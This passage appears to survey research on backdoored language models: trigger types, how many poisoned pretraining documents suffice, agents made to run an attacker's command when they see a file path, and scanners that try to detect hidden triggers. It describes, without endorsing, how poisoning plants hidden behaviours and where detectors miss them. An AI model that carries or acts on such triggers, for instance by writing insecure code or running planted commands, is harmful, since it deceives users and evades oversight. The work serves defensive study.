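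Many text triggers fall between inserted strings and rare topics. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with several kinds of trigger. One was the token "pls" added to the prompt, and another was any of several phrases for Joe Biden. A third was youthful slang, which changes the wording of the whole prompt and so is more like an overlay than a patch. A fourth group of models wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with nothing added to the prompt.

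The Musk trigger is natural but not rare, so a developer who asked a few hundred questions about public figures could easily come across it. Ordinary users also type "pls". A text trigger, however natural, is therefore like an edge case only if few ordinary prompts contain it.

### A target behaviour instead of a target label

Neural Cleanse can search the ten possible target labels of a ten-class classifier one by one, but a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write about $10^{45}$ different ten-token replies. The attacker also may not want one fixed reply. The target behaviours in the studies below include gibberish, a switch from English to German, insecure code and compliance with dangerous requests, each of which can take many forms.

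Researchers need a rule for deciding whether a reply counts as a success. They also need several samples per prompt, because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. A model without a backdoor may also sometimes show the target behaviour.

The difference between triggered and ordinary behavior can be small, as in a November 2025 case reported by The Hacker News (2025). In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time on ordinary prompts. The rate was 27.2% when the prompt placed the project in Tibet, although the location had no bearing on the coding task. The mention of Tibet acted like a natural trigger, but it is unclear from these rates whether anyone planted it. A tester who generated 100 programs with each kind of prompt could easily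 miss an 8-point difference, because the standard error on the difference would be about 6 percentage points.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Language models first learn to predict text collected largely from the web, a stage called pretraining. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker may be able to poison this text without access to the developer's systems. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the pretraining text, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount for a large model.

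Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Half of the models, spread across all four sizes, received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger ones saw far more clean text. The other half were of the two smaller sizes and received half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, meant to make the models write gibberish after a particular string. They trained each combination of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents three times.

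They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the text before it. For a reply of $n$ tokens with probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_n$,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q_i\Big)$$

A model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

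Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. The finding resembles Manoj and Blum's result for linear classifiers and may have a similar explanation. If the string appears nowhere else, more clean text adds no examples of the string followed by normal writing.

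Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor while fine-tuning an existing 8-billion-parameter model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the language to German. All these triggers were inserted strings, so the study does not show how many poisoned documents it would take to make a natural topic work as a trigger.

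Someone with access to a finished model can also plant a backdoor by editing its weights directly, as the security company Synacktiv describes.

### An agent triggered by a file path

In a harder test, 250 documents were not enough. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied agents that carry out requests by running commands on a user's computer. They tested whether poisoned pretraining text could make such an agent run an attacker's command. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned the models into agents with clean post-training, using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and practice on tasks with automatic checks.

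One trigger was a string of unusual characters, placed in a message or log excerpt attached to an unrelated task. The other was a file path containing the name "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at that company. The poisoned documents were written in two ways, and the table gives results for the more effective one after all post-training.

| Model size | Path: at least 1 success in 32 samples | Path: success per sample | String: at least 1 success in 32 samples | String: success per sample |
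|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the path trigger, the 32-sample result ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

#### What the 32-sample measure shows

Hu and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any reply contained the command. They argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and that the attacker needs only one success. The measure is reasonable for that purpose, but it can make a weak backdoor look strong. If each reply has a 2% chance of containing the command, the chance of at least one success is

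$$1-(1-0.02)^{32}\approx 48\%$$

The per-sample rate is more relevant for someone who makes a single request. With the path trigger, the largest model produced the command about half the time, not 92.7%.

Together, the two measures also show that the string trigger worked fairly often on a few prompts and rarely or never on the rest. If every prompt with the string had the same 1.8% chance of success per sample, about 44% of prompts would have succeeded at least once. Only 10.5% did, and their average success rate was about 17% per sample.

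The poisoned agents never produced the command on a standard set of 300 shell tasks. On other prompts without the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples. Under the 32-sample measure, they produced it on at most 1.0% of prompts, which is the fairer figure to compare with 92.7%.

#### Was the path really the trigger?

The prompts containing the path asked the agent to set something up, while the trigger-free prompts asked for other kinds of task. Hu and colleagues removed download and installation requests from the trigger-free set because such requests might activate the backdoor on their own. They report no test of the same setup requests with a different company's path. Models trained without poison never produced the command, so the poisoning caused the behaviour, but the results do not separate the effect of the path from that of the request. The request may also explain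 some of the path's advantage over the string.

The agents generalized beyond the exact paths in the poisoned text. After the first stage of post-training, the largest model's 32-sample success rate was 92.0% on paths absent from that text and 92.2% on paths that appeared in it. A path resembles a patch because someone can replace it while leaving most of the request unchanged. It also resembles an edge case because users at one company may type it for ordinary reasons and trigger the backdoor.

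With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate after post-training was 0.0% in every configuration tested, including the largest model with the path trigger. With 2,500 documents and the string trigger, the attack succeeded at least once on 1.4% of prompts in a single run of the largest model. So 250 documents is not a general threshold, though this doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, who measured a simpler behaviour without this post-training.

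Poisoning barely changed the agents' ordinary test scores. Hu and colleagues suggest checking commands before they run, restricting what the agent may do, and asking a person to confirm risky actions. None of these measures requires knowing the trigger.

### Searching for inserted strings

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. The defender prompts the model 510 times, with different sampling settings, using only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. Some of the resulting text often resembles the poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner then collects fragments that recur in this text and tests them as possible triggers.

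It scores each fragment by three signs:

- Later words in the prompt draw little on the fragment. The scanner reads this from the model's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones.
- The model becomes unusually certain about what to write next.
- Its replies differ from those it gives without the fragment.

Finally, the scanner adds the ten best fragments to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

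Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence when triggered, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Microsoft set a low false-positive rate as a goal in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), but 13 models are too few to establish one. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models.

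The test covered only fixed inserted strings, and at least 39 of the 41 models in the main group had the same string. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover triggers that vary or depend on context. For insecure code, the scanner counted a fragment only if it at least doubled the rate of vulnerable programs. An increase the size of DeepSeek-R1's when prompts mentioned Tibet, from 19% to 27.2%, would have been too small to count.

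A defender does not always need the exact trigger string to set off a backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful replies in backdoored models.

A string can produce harmful replies even if nobody planted it as a trigger. Hughes and colleagues studied a defender who knows which behaviour to look for but not the trigger. They tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves, so the test does not show whether a defender would have thought to try it. In one model, 97% of the random tokens also made it label dangerous prompts as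 safe, so a high rank meant little. Gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger and instead found general ways around the model's safeguards.

A customer without the model's files can only read its replies. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each reply back to the model as the next prompt. This method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds and raised a false alarm in 2 of 1,185 rounds (0.17%) on clean models. Both false alarms came from ordinary writing that happened to contain words similar to the trigger, such as "surveillance cameras". If both rates were the same for every model and round, 100 rounds would find about 89% of backdoors and raise a false alarm on about 16% of clean models.

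### Searching for topics and situations

Ordinary words interfere more with the search for a trigger when the trigger is a topic. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models with the Joe Biden trigger, phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time. The search could therefore narrow the trigger to prominent American politicians but could not identify it exactly. Hughes and colleagues say that a search over tokens cannot find the Musk trigger unless the defender already suspects him.

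The memorisation that Microsoft's scanner relies on may also be weaker for such triggers. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. When they tried to extract poisoned examples from it, only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger.

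Their own method starts with a public model that the defender trusts. The defender trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then compares the two on a larger set. With $h_\ell^s(x)$ and $h_\ell^r(x)$ for the suspect's and the trained model's activations at layer $\ell$, one version of the score for prompt $x$ is

$$s(x)=\sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell^r(x)-h_\ell^s(x)\rVert$$

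The trained model could not have learned the hidden behaviour, so the difference should be large on triggered prompts. It is also larger on related prompts, such as a remark about Hogwarts, so the defender may not need the exact trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts and measured how high the relevant groups ranked. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a single relevant group would score 0.5 if it ranked third and 0.33 if it ranked seventh. With the better version of the method, the Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For politically sensitive topics that a Chinese model may censor, the better score was 0.54, compared with 0.16 for a random order. These scores measure ranking quality, not detection rates, and the study gives no false-alarm rate for whole models.

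The set must also contain something close to the trigger. The researchers included a few related groups that they would expect in any large collection. If a topic came up once in 100,000 prompts, a random set of 5,180 would have about a 5% chance of including it, although related topics might be more common.

The backdoored model in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) writes insecure code when it infers that it is working alongside other AI agents. An AI auditor reported a hidden rule in all ten runs on this model, but also in nine of ten on a clean one. It named the correct trigger in nine runs on the backdoored model and none on the clean one, which distinguished the two models much better. However, the auditor could compare output with and without the trigger, while a defender looking for a rare-topic trigger might have no triggered output at all.

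Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, give a reason to expect false alarms when the defender doesn't know which behaviour to look for. An ordinary model already contains countless links between input and behaviour that resemble backdoors. For example, an instruction to answer in Spanish changes every reply that follows, but nobody considers it an attack.

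Comparing model weights can reveal a backdoor without prompts that contain the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, subtracted the weights of a public base model from those of a fine-tuned version and translated the main differences into words. They tied the same hidden behaviour to an inserted string in one model and to the topic of classical music in another. Across all their backdoors, the best method put a word that revealed the backdoor among its first ten words in 11 of 12 settings.

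They call this a way to compare methods, not a detector, because they had to know the revealing word in advance to score the results. The defender also needs the original base model. A related method that searched for the trigger itself ranked it just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. Finding an unusual topic in the weights therefore shows that the fine-tuning data contained it, but the defender still has to test whether the topic changes the model's behaviour.
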